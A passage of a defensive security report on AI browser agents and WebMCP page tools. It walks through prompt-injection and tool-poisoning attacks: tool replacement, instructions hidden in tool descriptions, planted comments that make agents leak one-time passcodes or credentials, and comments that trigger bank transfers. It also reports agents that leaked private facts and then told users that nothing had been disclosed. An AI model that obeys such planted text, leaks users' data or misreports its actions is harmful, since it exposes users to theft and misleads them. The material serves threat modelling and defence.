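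In August 2026, Chrome for Developers described WebMCP as available only in origin-isolated pages, whose origin stays the same for as long as the tool exists. This excluded pages that could still use `document.domain`, an old feature that lets two subdomains relax the same-origin check between them. The isolation requirement does not appear in the October version of the documentation, so a threat model should not rely on it without testing a current browser.

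The browser is also due to check data against the schema, because in March the group made it responsible for validating tool definitions, inputs and outputs. This check would catch a number in a field meant for a date, but not a hostile sentence in a text field, since that is still valid text.

The page supplies all three hints. `readOnlyHint` means the tool changes nothing. `untrustedContentHint` means the result may contain text from users or other outside sources. `consequentialHint` means the tool does something significant or hard to undo, such as transferring money. The browser does not compare any of these hints with what the function actually does. According to the draft, as quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior".

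An agent can still make some use of the hints. The untrusted-content and consequential hints should make the agent more careful, so believing a false one does little harm. A false read-only hint is more dangerous because it can remove a confirmation that the user needed, and a hostile site has good reason to set one. Yet Chrome for Developers' June 2026 advice to agent builders allows a tool's description or read-only hint to override the default assumption that the tool changes something.

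| Control | Who applies it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secure connection | Browser | Hostile sites can use encryption too |
| Permissions policy | Browser | Scripts loaded directly into the page can register tools |
| `exposedTo` | Browser | Injected text can still lead an agent to call the tool |
| Schema checks | Browser, under the March decision | A valid text field can contain an instruction |
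| Three hints | The page sets them and the agent decides what to do | The page can lie or leave them out |

### A draft that browser makers disagree about

The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* carries a notice that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one, but sites already use it. Chrome has offered it since version 149 as an origin trial, in which the browser turns the feature on for visitors to sites that sign up. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page offers the trial for Edge and lists 17 November 2026 as its expiry date. Yoav Weiss, who is deploying WebMCP on a large number of Shopify storefronts, says the stores have tools for tasks such as searching the catalogue and managing orders.

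Figures from Chrome's trial show that the imperative interface matters more for security than the declarative one. In a comment published in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), Farolino reported about 172 million registrations of imperative tools and about 20,000 of declarative ones. (TAG is the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews proposals for their effect on the web as a whole.) An imperative tool can run any code the developer likes, while a declarative tool is tied to a form that the user can inspect. The figures count registrations, so they don't measure how many sites have tools or how often agents call them.

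*Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a November 2025 slide deck by Victor Huang of Microsoft, assumes that agents can inherit the user's identity and context from the browser. It also assumes that they may have information about the user, such as browsing history and payment details, and can access context from several websites. The last assumption makes page tools a cross-site problem. If an agent can access context from only one site, a bad tool there can collect little that the site doesn't already have. The Washington tests showed that products differ in whether agents have this cross-site access, so it needs checking for each agent in the inventory.

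In June, the team behind WebKit, the browser engine in Apple's Safari, formally opposed WebMCP in a statement. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, attributes it to Mike Wyrzykowski. The team argues that if a site is hard for an agent to use, developers should improve the page's HTML and its ARIA attributes, which describe the page to screen readers, because this would also benefit human users. The team also doubts that tools would be as reliable as their supporters hope, since the model still chooses a tool by interpreting a name and description that nobody can verify.

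Farolino asked WebKit whether a declarative-only version would be acceptable and, if not, what changes to the imperative interface would help. In August, Farolino (2026) made a fuller case to the TAG, noting that Apple's own Siri operates Mac apps through explicit functions much like imperative page tools, even though Mac apps are known for good accessibility. Farolino also cited independent developers' tests in which WebMCP used an eighth to a third as many tokens as operating the interface and was four to five times as fast. These are good arguments for having tools, but they don't resolve WebKit's concern about unverifiable descriptions.

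Farolino argued that agents can also mix data between sites through ordinary HTML forms, so the solution has to come from the agent and the browser around it. Matthew Atkinson of the TAG saw the point but said that adding WebMCP to the web platform would make things worse if the security problems stayed unresolved. Farolino seems right about mixing data, since the attack on the mailbox in the first part of this report needed no page tools. But the argument doesn't cover attacks on the list of tools, because that list wouldn't exist without WebMCP.

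The reviews are still open. On 26 October the TAG published a list of concerns, which it said was not a final decision. One concern is that sites will offer functions that only agents can reach. The TAG also plans a separate document on agentic browsing. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, seems more open to the idea than Apple. Farolino said in October that the editors were working with Mozilla on changes to win its support. The privacy and security reviews had no official outcome when the group met in August, according to a later *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), though a separate W3C threat-modelling exercise was under way.

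### Tools that mislead an agent

An attacker can put instructions in a tool's name, description or input schema. The model reads these before it calls any tool, so they can do harm even if the agent never uses the tool. Huang's example is a weather tool whose listing includes an instruction to hand over the user's location. The attacker must control the site or a script on it, and a hostile site could put the same instruction in its page text. A tool listing may be more persuasive, though, because the model normally gets instructions on how to do things from it.

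An honest site's tool can return hostile text. A webmail search tool, working correctly, may return a stranger's message that contains instructions for the agent. The untrusted-content hint is most useful here, because an honest site has reason to warn the agent. Huang also describes the reverse, in which an input to a tool carries an injection aimed at the site, especially if the site has its own agent to handle the input.

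A tool may also behave differently from its description. For example, a tool described as read-only may send its inputs to an outside server. A subtler problem is a tool that requests more information than it needs. Huang compares a dress-search tool that takes a size and a price with one that also requests age, pregnancy status and location. A helpful agent that knows these details might provide them, and the site could then profile a visitor who never gave a name.

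Some mismatches don't involve an attacker. A tool called "finalizeCart" might show the contents of the basket or complete the purchase. Huang's slides note that this isn't really a security concern, but the user could end up paying for an unwanted order. InfoQ (2026) gives the example of a refund tool that keeps working after its refund policy has gone out of date. An agent would call the tool anyway, although a human employee might notice the problem.

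### Scripts that replace or remove a site's tools

Commercial websites often load scripts from advertising and analytics companies. These scripts run with the page's origin, so they can register tools there too. An early version of WebMCP had a function that let one script overwrite tools registered by another. The WebMCP group removed it in March, but other ways of replacing a tool remained.

In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested several of them in June. They assumed that an attacker had compromised a third-party script on an otherwise legitimate site. Such a script can already read the page and act on the site as the user, much as in cross-site scripting. By changing the tools, it can also try to obtain information that the agent has but the page lacks, such as data from another tab. But each test task took place on a single site, so the study measures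 how easily a script can redirect an agent, not how much another site would lose.

The researchers gave three models four tasks: saving an article to a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, checking out with a coupon, and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker's server. In this set-up, any call to that tool sent the data.

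In the replacement attack, the script unregistered a genuine tool and registered its own under the same name. In the registration race, the script registered its tool under the site's chosen name before the site could. The other attacks left the site's tools in place and added one designed to look necessary, for instance by including an instruction in its description to always call it before sending an email. One attack hid the instruction near the start of a 1,203-word description full of compliance language. The combined attack used methods from both groups.

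| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a registered tool | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Register the name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Instruction in description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Instruction in very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
| Combined | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

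Taking over a tool's name worked almost every time but usually broke the task, so a user would probably notice a problem. The misleading descriptions worked less often, but the agent usually still finished the task, so a user who received the sales report might have no reason to suspect that a copy had gone elsewhere.

A better model may resist a misleading description, as Claude did with the long one, but it can do little about a takeover because it sees only the tool the attacker has left in the list. Both takeover attacks also worked every time on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The long description would be easy to block because it far exceeds the 500 characters that Chrome recommends, but an instruction to call a tool first fits within that limit.

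In a separate test, replacing a tool always worked if it was done before the agent started, but never after the agent had read the tool list. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where replacing a tool during the session worked 94 percent of the time. Lee, Chang and colleagues note that the two set-ups differ but don't fully explain the difference in results. Misleading descriptions worked at any stage, though less well towards the end of a task.

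Another test varied the parts of a tool's listing one at a time. Setting only the read-only hint gave an average success rate of 87 percent, while no model called the tool in the comparison test. The tools' names may explain much of this difference, so the result may overstate how much agents trust the hint. The tool with the hint was called "audit_logger", and the comparison tool had the more neutral name "diagnostic_probe". When the researchers tried the read-only hint across all four tasks with a different tool, the success rate was only 6 percent.

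The researchers also tried two defences. One tied each tool name to the origin that registered it and rejected other origins' attempts to reuse it. The other limited what data third-party tools could receive. Each reduced the success rate of the attacks it targeted to zero. Under the data limit, agents still called the malicious tool in most attempts, but the task data never reached the attacker. This is encouraging because it means a defence can work even when the model is deceived.

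However, the researchers simulated the origin labels. In a real browser, an advertising script and the site's own scripts share one origin, so a rule based on origin cannot distinguish them. The tests also ran on a polyfill, a JavaScript stand-in for the browser feature, rather than on Chrome's own implementation.

### Tool ownership and a second model

*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, August 2026) tries to protect tools from scripts with the same origin. When a script registers a tool, the system gives the script a credential that other scripts cannot forge, and only a script with that credential can replace or remove the tool. This is the same idea as the capability Hardy preferred for the Tymshare compiler. Replacement and removal attacks succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the credential and in none of 20 with it.

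The credential proves that a script registered a tool, but not that the site trusts the script. An attacker who registers first gets both the name and a valid credential, so the registration race, which always worked in the June study, is still possible. To prevent it, the researchers propose that browsers record which script registered each tool and that sites declare which scripts they trust. They have not tested either idea.

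Their system also labels each tool as trusted, needing attention or untrusted, based on its credential and its behaviour. If a supposedly read-only tool contacts an outside server, the system relabels it as untrusted, but the tool may already have sent the first batch of data by then. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads suspicious text before it reaches the model that can. A later part of the report examines this pattern.

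The researchers compared four levels of defence against instructions in descriptions and in results, with 80 runs for each combination:

| Defence | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Removing text by fixed rules | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Second model judges the text | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

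Labels alone made almost no difference. Every script that registered a tool received a valid credential, including the attacker's, so the check on where a tool came from never failed. Labels also couldn't reflect hostile text in a tool's results, because the system assigned them at registration, before that text existed. The researchers suggest that a "trusted" label made agents slightly more willing to follow bad descriptions, but the difference between 69 and 71 runs is too small to show this.

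Removing the text worked better, but it left the tool's name in place. The researchers then kept the hostile description the same and changed only the name. No attacks got past the fixed rules when the name was irrelevant to the task, but 70 percent did when it suggested an essential step, because the agent called the tool that sounded right. The second model stopped the attack at every level of relevance by judging the description before the agent could act on it.

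Tool names also explain the two result attacks that got past the second model. Each attack used one tool to return the hostile text and another, with an innocent description, to send the data out. The agent called the sending tool because of its name, in the same turn as the first tool or earlier, so the second model had no hostile text to detect yet.

The zero for descriptions comes from 80 independent runs, so the true rate could still be almost 4 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. More importantly, those 80 attacks were fixed in advance. The researchers also tested an adaptive attacker who knew the second model's instructions and could see whether each attempt had worked. This attacker got 15 of 16 payloads through, typically after a single rewrite, by moving the lure from the description into the tool's name, and so didn't have to fool the second model about the description.

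The proposed fix is to hold back all tool calls until the system has checked every tool's name and description, but this might miss a tool that sends data but has an ordinary name and a harmless description. Limiting what data each tool can receive, as in the June study, looks like the stronger protection against such a tool, because it doesn't depend on recognising the tool as hostile.

In the tests, agents completed almost as many tasks with the second model in place (56 of 80) as they did with neither an attack nor a defence (61 of 80). The difference isn't statistically significant, but with so few runs the true drop in the completion rate could still be more than ten percentage points. As in June, the experiments used a polyfill, so the ownership results show that the design can work but don't show that any browser offers it.

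### Add the tools to the inventory

An inventory needs an entry for each tool, and Chrome's Model Context Tool Inspector extension can list the tools on an open page and call them by hand. It's worth checking the list more than once, because a script can change it while the page is open. The hints belong in the entry as the site's claims, next to what the tool can actually do. For the sample session, the four crossings that Trail of Bits named give the following entries:

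| Tool | Hints an honest site would set | Crossings it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Webmail: search mail | Read-only, untrusted content | CTX_IN, because it returns private mail; INJECTION, because strangers wrote some of it |
| Webmail: save a draft | None | REV_CTX_IN, because it changes the mailbox |
| Forum: search threads | Read-only, untrusted content | INJECTION through posts; CTX_OUT through the search text |
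| Forum: post a reply | Consequential | REV_CTX_IN, because it acts as the user; CTX_OUT to everyone who reads the forum |

The forum's search tool can leak private data even though it changes nothing and its read-only hint is accurate. Whatever the agent types into the search goes to the forum's server, so an agent that has just read the mailbox could include a private detail in a search.

Each entry should also list the scripts that could replace the tool, including any advertising or analytics code on the page. In the sample session, the shopping extension belongs on that list for both sites, because it can run scripts in every page. The tests in *WebMCP-Phalanx* did not cover extensions, so they don't show that a tool credential would stop this one.

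## Trace how data can leave one site through another

An agent that has read a user's mail could enter some of it on another site, for example in a forum's search box. The agent reads the mail because the user asked it to, so an attacker only has to influence what the agent does on the other site. The attacker does not need to break into the mailbox or run a script in it.

### The path in four steps

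In the sample session, suppose the user asks the assistant to find a booking reference in an email, and later asks it to answer a question in a forum thread. The reference can leave the mailbox as follows:

1. The agent reads the email on the source site, the mailbox.
2. The booking reference stays in the agent's interaction history, along with the rest of the email.
3. On the sink site, the forum, the agent reads a comment in which a stranger has planted an instruction to include the reference in any reply.
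4. The agent writes the reference into its reply and posts it, and the stranger reads it there.

Both requests are ordinary, and the user expects the agent to post on the forum. If the agent asks for approval before posting, the question will look normal, so the user will catch the leak only by reading the reply itself.

The agent can also read the attacker's text first and fetch the private data afterwards. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a 2025 attack on Comet that began when the user asked for a summary of a Reddit post. A comment there led the agent to open Gmail, where the user was logged in, and read a one-time passcode. The agent then posted the passcode and the user's email address as a reply on Reddit, which gave the attacker enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. Clearing the agent's history before it read the comment would not have prevented the theft,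 because the attack didn't need any mail to be there. Unlike the four-step version, where the data is already in the history when the agent reaches the attacker's text, this version works only if the agent can open another site by itself.

### Who controls the planted text

An attacker who owns the sink site controls the whole page, including its form fields and scripts. A script can read a text box while the agent is still typing in it, so the attacker may have the data before the agent asks whether to press Submit. Becoming an owner can be as easy as creating a Google Form. Wang and colleagues treat an attacker who does so as the owner of that page, even though the address belongs to Google. A list of approved host names that includes Google's would let the form through.

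An attacker who can only post on the sink site has less control than one who owns it. The instruction has to fit into a comment or review, and the agent has to put the data somewhere the attacker can read it. That is easy on a public forum, though everyone else can read the data too. The attacker's advantage over an owner is that the user already visits the forum, so the attacker doesn't have to lure them to an unfamiliar site.

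In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) add an attacker who controls a frame, such as an advertisement, inside a page the user trusts. They also point out that the source and the sink can be on the same site. For example, an agent could copy private account details from a shop's website into a public comment on that site. A defence that only compares origins, such as Wang and colleagues' SOPGuard, would not detect this because both places have the same origin.

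### Open tabs, tabs visited in turn, and frames

There are three ways for an agent to end up holding one site's data while it works on another. A product may block one and allow the others.

| Arrangement | How the agent gets the source site's data | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Two tabs open at once | It reads the other tab during the task | The browser withholds a tab until the user shares it |
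| Two sites visited in turn | The data is still in its history | The agent starts the second task with an empty history |
| One site in a frame inside the other | It reads the page and the frame together | The browser keeps frames from the agent, or the source site refuses to appear in one |

In the Washington tests, Comet did not read a tab from another site. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it still carried data between sites, because it had worked on the source site before it reached the sink. An inventory entry that an agent cannot read other tabs therefore rules out only direct reading. The agent may still carry data from a site it worked on earlier.

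Products also differ in whether a conversation continues when the user changes tabs. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that it continued in Chrome with Gemini and in Edge, and in Claude for Chrome with the user's permission. It did not continue in the other five set-ups, although some of those could draw on past chats.

### The Washington data-theft case

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft in both directions between a frame and its surrounding page on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version, the attacker controlled the surrounding page and took the frame's content through the self-submitting form in their worked example. In the other, the attacker controlled the frame and took content from the surrounding page.

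The second version could expose what the user has typed into the page as well as its published text, because an agent may read both. Atlas in Agent Mode could read even a masked password. A malicious advertisement next to a half-completed form might therefore obtain details the user had not yet submitted.

The researchers found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all read another site's frame and enter text on a page, which are the preconditions for the attack. They did not demonstrate a successful attack on any of the three. They had no working prompt injection for these products, and developing one was not a goal of the study.

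OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection. The paper lists Perplexity among the companies that had not replied, but the University of Washington later said Perplexity had also declined the report. Google, Microsoft and Brave responded constructively.

OpenAI's reason reflects a disagreement about what should keep the sites apart. If the model is supposed to do it, a report has to show the model failing. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that this makes the same-origin policy only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. They seem right about the design, because the browser's own check works regardless of the text on a page, but OpenAI had a fair point about the evidence.

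In June, the security firm LayerX demonstrated an attack it calls BioShocking. An attacker's page presented a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, which led the agent to treat what followed as part of a game. The page then instructed the agent to visit a second address and copy text it found there. That address redirected the agent to a GitHub repository that the victim used for work, where the agent copied login credentials and sent them to the attacker. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attack worked on all six products LayerX tested, including Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's extension.

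LayerX used a harmless text file in place of real credentials, and the article gives no success rates. Still, the attack completed every step from planted text to stolen data, which the Washington researchers had managed on Atlas only with a simplified injection. The agent was told to open an address on the attacker's own site, which redirected it to GitHub. A defence that checked only the first address would not have detected the real target.

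LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas and that Perplexity closed the report without acting. Anthropic attempted a fix, which LayerX said had failed.

### How SOPBench measures the path

Individual demonstrations provide little evidence of how often an attack works. Wang and colleagues built SOPBench, published in June 2026, to measure this across many pairs of sites.

The benchmark has ten kinds of source site: online shops, banks, airlines, email, calendars, messages, HR portals, document workspaces, insurers and pharmacies. The five sink sites imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, which makes 50 source-sink pairs. A language model generated most of the pages and filled them with invented personal data, so the tests could not leak anything to a real service.

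In each run, the user gives the agent an ordinary task on the source site, such as finding the delivery address for the latest order, and then another on the sink site, such as replying to a comment. The planted instruction is where the second task will take the agent, such as in the comment the user wants it to reply to.

The researchers wrote one set of instructions by hand and worded them to look like normal content for the site. For the optimised attack, a language model wrote variants of the instruction, and the researchers ran each variant through the full task on both sites. Another model scored each result and explained why the attempt had worked or failed. The next round started from the best variants.

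Wang and colleagues tested five browsers. Three were open source (VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS), and each ran with three OpenAI models, 100 times per pair of sites. The other two, Comet and Atlas, needed manual operation, so they had only three runs per pair and faced only the hand-written attack.

A run counted as a violation only if the data written to the sink site exactly matched what the attacker had asked for. An agent that revealed half an address would count as safe, so the reported rates may understate how often any private data escaped.

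The design also favours the attacker because the researchers matched each planted instruction to the information that the agent had just handled on the source site. A stranger posting on Reddit would not normally know that a reader had just looked up a prescription, and would have to guess or ask for something more general. The rates may therefore be too high for an attacker who doesn't know what the user has been doing.

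### What SOPBench found

The success rate depended heavily on the pair of sites. Under the hand-written attack, BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 leaked data from the HR portal to Reddit in 3 percent of runs. It leaked data to Google Forms in 100 percent of runs for nine of the ten source sites. The table shows the average rate across the ten source sites for three sinks, Reddit, Google Forms and X.

| Sink site | Attacker's position | Hand-written attack: range (average) | Optimised attack: range (average) |
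|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Can post | 0.03–0.42 (0.20) | 0.31–0.73 (0.54) |
| X | Can post | 0.27–0.71 (0.54) | 0.43–0.83 (0.69) |
| Google Forms | Owns the form | 0.81–1.00 (0.98) | 0.84–1.00 (0.98) |

Google Forms is the only sink in SOPBench that the attacker owns, so the results don't establish that owning the sink site makes an attack nearly certain to succeed. Attacks may instead succeed there because a form exists to collect information, which makes an extra request for an address look more natural than it would in a comment thread. The pattern also reversed in SeeAct with GPT-5.4-mini, where the hand-written attack averaged 0.66 on Google Forms and 0.87 on Reddit.

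The leak rate also depended heavily on the software around the model. With GPT-5.4 and the hand-written attack, SeeAct leaked pharmacy data to Reddit in 95% of runs and BrowserOS in 5%. BrowserOS warns its model about prompt injection, which may partly explain its lower rate. The optimised attack raised that rate to 31%, so whatever protected BrowserOS was less effective against an attacker who could keep rewording the text.

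Optimisation usually helped the attacker. In SeeAct with OpenAI's o3 model, it raised the airlines-to-Reddit success rate from 0.42 to 0.84. But in VisualWebArena with the same model, the airlines-to-GitHub rate fell from 1.00 to 0.76. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better, so an analyst should take the higher figure for each pair of sites.

Three runs per pair are too few to rank the pairs on the commercial browsers, but the totals over all 50 pairs are more informative. Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked the requested data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comet had refused a crude instruction on a page in the Washington tests a few months earlier. The SOPBench result supports recording such a refusal as "declines" rather than "cannot".

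Generated pages might be easier to attack than real ones, so the researchers also tested BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages. With GPT-5.4 and the hand-written attack, the rates from email, insurance and airline sites to X were between 0.40 and 0.61, compared with 0.27 to 0.55 on the generated pages. The generated pages therefore do not seem to have inflated the results. Newer models and safeguards may well change the rates, so these figures are a poor forecast for any current product.

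### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS without any planted text. Their task was to summarise a page, including its frame, in a text box. The frame held a page from an email, insurance or airline site, and BrowserOS put data from that page in the text box in every run, with all three models.

The agent was arguably doing what the user had asked, but the user may not have realised that part of the page came from another site or that the text box belonged to a different company. The 1.00 rate measures how an agent behaves once this arrangement exists, not how often users will encounter it. Sensitive sites usually prevent it.

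When the agent visited the two sites separately and found no planted text, the researchers saw no leaks. This result covers only data that the agent writes into the sink site. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentTell* that an agent can also reveal information through its choice of link or button.

In one example, a user asks the agent to look up their role in a trade union's members list, and then to register them for a community event. The event's website offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or without any organisation. If the agent chooses the union's option, the website's operator learns of the user's membership from the site's access log, even though the agent has typed nothing about it.

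The study covered 20 kinds of private fact and six models. Every session included an instruction not to tell any website about the user's other accounts or personal details. The second site always offered a general option that completed the task equally well. In the 7,630 sessions where the agent had first read the private fact, it chose the option that revealed that fact 61.1 percent of the time.

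The comparison sessions show that the first site influenced the choice. Agents that went straight to the second site picked the general option in 87.2 percent of sessions, compared with 31.2 percent for agents that had read the private fact. The researchers also changed the fact from session to session and shuffled the options, so a preference for one answer or position cannot explain the result.

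Some facts leaked much more than others. Shahriar and colleagues compared how often agents chose the revealing option with and without having read the fact. Reading it raised the rate by less than 3 percentage points for the name of the user's bank or health provider, but by an average of 83 points for ten other kinds of fact, including occupation, subscription tier and document ownership. Perhaps agents recognise naming a bank as a disclosure but see choosing a page for doctors as ordinary helpfulness.

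The 61.1 percent probably includes choices that some users would accept. A doctor looking for useful articles, for example, may want the doctors' page even after asking for privacy in general terms. The choice is harder to defend when the fact revealed is union membership, or when the agent had already recognised the problem. In 18.1 percent of the sessions, the agent noted before reaching the second site that it must not share the information, and in 56.7 percent of those it still revealed the fact.

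The agent's report is not a reliable check for leaks either. In 34.5 percent of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user it had disclosed no personal or account information.

These leaks are hard for a filter to catch. *SPILLage* (2026) separates oversharing through typed text from oversharing through clicks, scrolling and other navigation, and notes that text filters detect only the first kind. A detector for prompt injection would not help either, because the website contains no hostile instruction. A site owner could even design a menu so that the option an agent chooses reveals a private fact about its user.

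Across the kinds of fact that could be compared, the average increase was 70.7 points when the agent's first task required the private fact and 32.0 when it didn't. All the tests used simple test websites and software that kept the agent's full history, so products that shorten or clear the history between sites may leak less.

### Questions to ask about each pair of tabs

Direction matters, because a mailbox may leak to a forum even if nothing private can go the other way. Each site also needs checking against itself, in case it has both private and public areas. For n open sites, that makes n² pairs, or nine for the sample session's three tabs. For each pair and each agent, the analyst can ask:

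1. What private data can the agent read on the source site, including frames and anything the user has typed?
2. Can the agent still have that data when it reaches the sink site, or go back and fetch it?
3. Who can put text in front of the agent there: the owner, anyone who can post, or a company with a frame on the page?
4. Where could the agent put the data, and who could read it? This includes search boxes, web addresses and the choice between options, as well as comments and forms.
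5. What would stop the transfer, and does it depend on the model's judgement?

Deliberate theft is possible if the first four questions have an answer and nothing outside the model blocks the transfer. Even if nobody could have planted text, data can still leak without an attacker, so the pair stays on the list.

In the sample session, the assistant can carry data from the mailbox to the forum once the user shares the mailbox tab. Strangers write the forum's posts, and anyone can read a reply. If the assistant keeps the same conversation when it returns to the forum, only the model's judgement keeps the mail out of a reply.

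Data can also leak through the mailbox alone, because a stranger's email could contain an instruction to send private messages back to that stranger. The assistant's model is supposed to ask before sending, but a successful injection might make it skip that step. From the start, the shopping agent can move data from the bank to the forum, and the only safeguard is its maker's instruction to the model.

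## Trace how one site can trigger actions on another

In action forgery, text planted on one site leads the agent to submit a form, change a setting or call a page tool on another. An attacker who wants a payment made or a message sent doesn't need to get any data back. In the sample session, a stranger's forum post could lead the shopping agent to fill in the bank's payment form, and the attack would succeed once the bank accepted the form.

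This attack starts on the public site and does its damage on the private one, whereas data theft usually moves data from the private site to the public one.

### Comparison with cross-site request forgery

Action forgery has the same aim as cross-site request forgery (CSRF), but the request takes a different route. The table follows a forged bank payment through both attacks.

| Step | CSRF | Action forgery |
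|---|---|---|
| The attacker prepares | A form addressed to the bank, with the recipient filled in | Text in a place the agent will read |
| The user | Visits the attacker's page while logged in to the bank | Has an agent read the page while logged in to the bank |
| The request starts on | The attacker's page | The bank's own page |
| The login cookie | Goes with the request unless the bank has restricted it | Goes with the request |
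| The CSRF token | Is missing, so the bank can reject the request | Is present and valid |
| The bank's reply | The attacker cannot read it | The agent reads it and can continue |

Other sites cannot read the secret token in the bank's form, so the right token proves only that a request came from the bank's own page. When an agent fills in and submits the real form, the browser sends the token with the other fields, even if the agent doesn't know it exists. A longer or single-use token would make no difference. Page tools get past the token in the same way.

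An agent can also do more for the attacker than a forged request could. In CSRF, the attacker has to write the request in advance and can't see the reply, so a payment that takes several pages is harder to forge. An agent can find the right button, read an error message and try again. But a model may ignore the planted text, whereas a browser can't judge whether to send a forged request. The attack also requires the agent to have access to the bank's site.

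These attacks can also cause non-financial harm. Shapira and colleagues demonstrated nine kinds of attack, including impersonating the user, switching on the camera without permission and denial of service.

### The Washington case

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated action forgery on Claude for Chrome, using a page that contained a frame from another site. The frame included an instruction, and Claude asked the user whether to follow it. After the user answered "Yes", Claude ran JavaScript in the surrounding page to add the words "Summary Done!". The change was harmless, but the same-origin policy would have stopped the frame's own scripts from making it.

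The user had to approve the frame's instruction, so the demonstration did not include a working prompt injection. It shows what the agent could do after accepting an instruction from another site, but not how often it would accept one. Claude asked for approval even though it was running in the mode that skips confirmations, so the question probably came from the model's own caution, which counts as "declines" in the inventory.

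Action forgery is more dangerous when an agent can run scripts than when it can only click. An agent that clicks has to use the buttons and fields on the page, and a user who is watching can see what it does. A script can send requests directly from the page, with the user's cookies, without changing the screen. It could also alter what the page displays, so that the user checks one account number while the form sends another.

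The researchers concluded that action forgery was also possible on ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini and Comet if the attacker had a working prompt injection, but they did not demonstrate it on those products.

### A blog comment aimed at a bank tab

mint.security's *Beware of the tiny agents in your browser* describes a test that began with a comment under a news article and ended with a completed transfer in a bank tab. The model was Gemini Nano, which Chrome runs on the user's own computer. Web pages and extensions can use it through Chrome's Prompt API, which became generally available to websites in May 2026. Google originally released Nano in two sizes, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, so it is a very small model by current standards.

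The testers built two extensions around it, and both started automatically on every page the user opened. One read the page once, got a complete list of actions from the model and carried them out. The other worked in a loop, as commercial agents generally do, choosing each action after seeing the result of the previous one. Both could fill in a field, click an element and send a web request. The looping agent could also list the open tabs and read them. The fill and click tools worked on any open tab, including ones the user wasn't looking at.

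In the transfer test, the user had a bank's page open in one tab and opened the article in another. One of the four comments came from an account that posed as a bank security service and had a verified badge. The comment told the agent to send the bank page's contents to an outside server, fill in the recipient's account and the amount, and click the button to send the transfer. The single-pass agent did all of this while the user was still on the article. The user would learn of the transfer only on returning to the bank tab, where a message said it was complete.

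In a second test, a comment led an agent to send information about all the open tabs to the testers' server. The test's summary lists only the tabs' addresses and titles, but according to the detailed account, the agent also sent their visible text.

The reported success rates come from five runs per variant. One version of the transfer attack, which relied on confusing the model about roles, failed all five times, while other variants worked all five times. The wording probably mattered, since a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. But five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 55 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. mint.security gives no separate figures for the looping agent.

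The test shows that ordinary tools are enough for this attack. Neither extension had a tool for transferring money, and Chrome allowed every step because the extensions had permission to work on all sites. If a commercial extension has the same tools and permissions, the browser won't stop the attack there either, whatever model the extension uses.

The test cannot show how often a commercial agent would obey such a comment. Commercial agents generally use much larger models, and their makers try to train them to resist planted instructions. The test extensions also lacked safeguards that some products have, such as asking before a payment or withholding tabs the user hasn't shared. The test bank page made the transfer after a single click, while many real banks would ask for a code before paying a new recipient.

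mint.security nevertheless argues that Comet, Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Copilot in Edge have the same structural exposure. That goes too far. In the Washington tests, Copilot could not act on pages at all, and Comet did not read tabs from other sites.

### How tools combine

In the transfer test, the agent made a payment by filling in a field and clicking a button, which are fairly harmless actions separately. An inventory that rates each tool by itself would miss this risk. Removing one tool may not help much either. Removing the web-request tool would have stopped the agent from sending the bank page's contents to the outside server that way, but the agent could still have made the transfer.

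The sample session has a similar combination. The webmail site's tool for saving drafts cannot send anything, but once the user shares the mailbox tab, the assistant can also click. It could save a draft with that tool and then press Send on the page. The only remaining safeguard is that its model is supposed to ask first.

An attacker can also supply one tool and rely on the agent to combine it with legitimate ones. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines this attack in LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents. Developers give an agent a pool of ready-made tools, and the model chooses among them. The paper assumes that one tool in the pool is malicious and poses as a helper for another.

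For example, LangChain's YouTube search tool requires a comma-separated list as input. The malicious helper was presented as a way to prepare that list, so the agent called it first. This could work even when the helper was unnecessary. GPT-4o mini could provide the stock symbols of public companies without a tool, but it still tended to call one that was presented as a way to look them up.

Once the agent calls the helper, the attacker can use it in two ways:

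- **Harvesting** means collecting data from other tools or from the rest of the task. A tool that claims to check a location can also request the user's current address, supposedly to compare the two.
- **Polluting** means changing the data that another tool receives or returns. A tool that claimed to validate financial data raised share prices by 10 percent. In another run, a helper replaced Netflix's stock symbol with Nike's.

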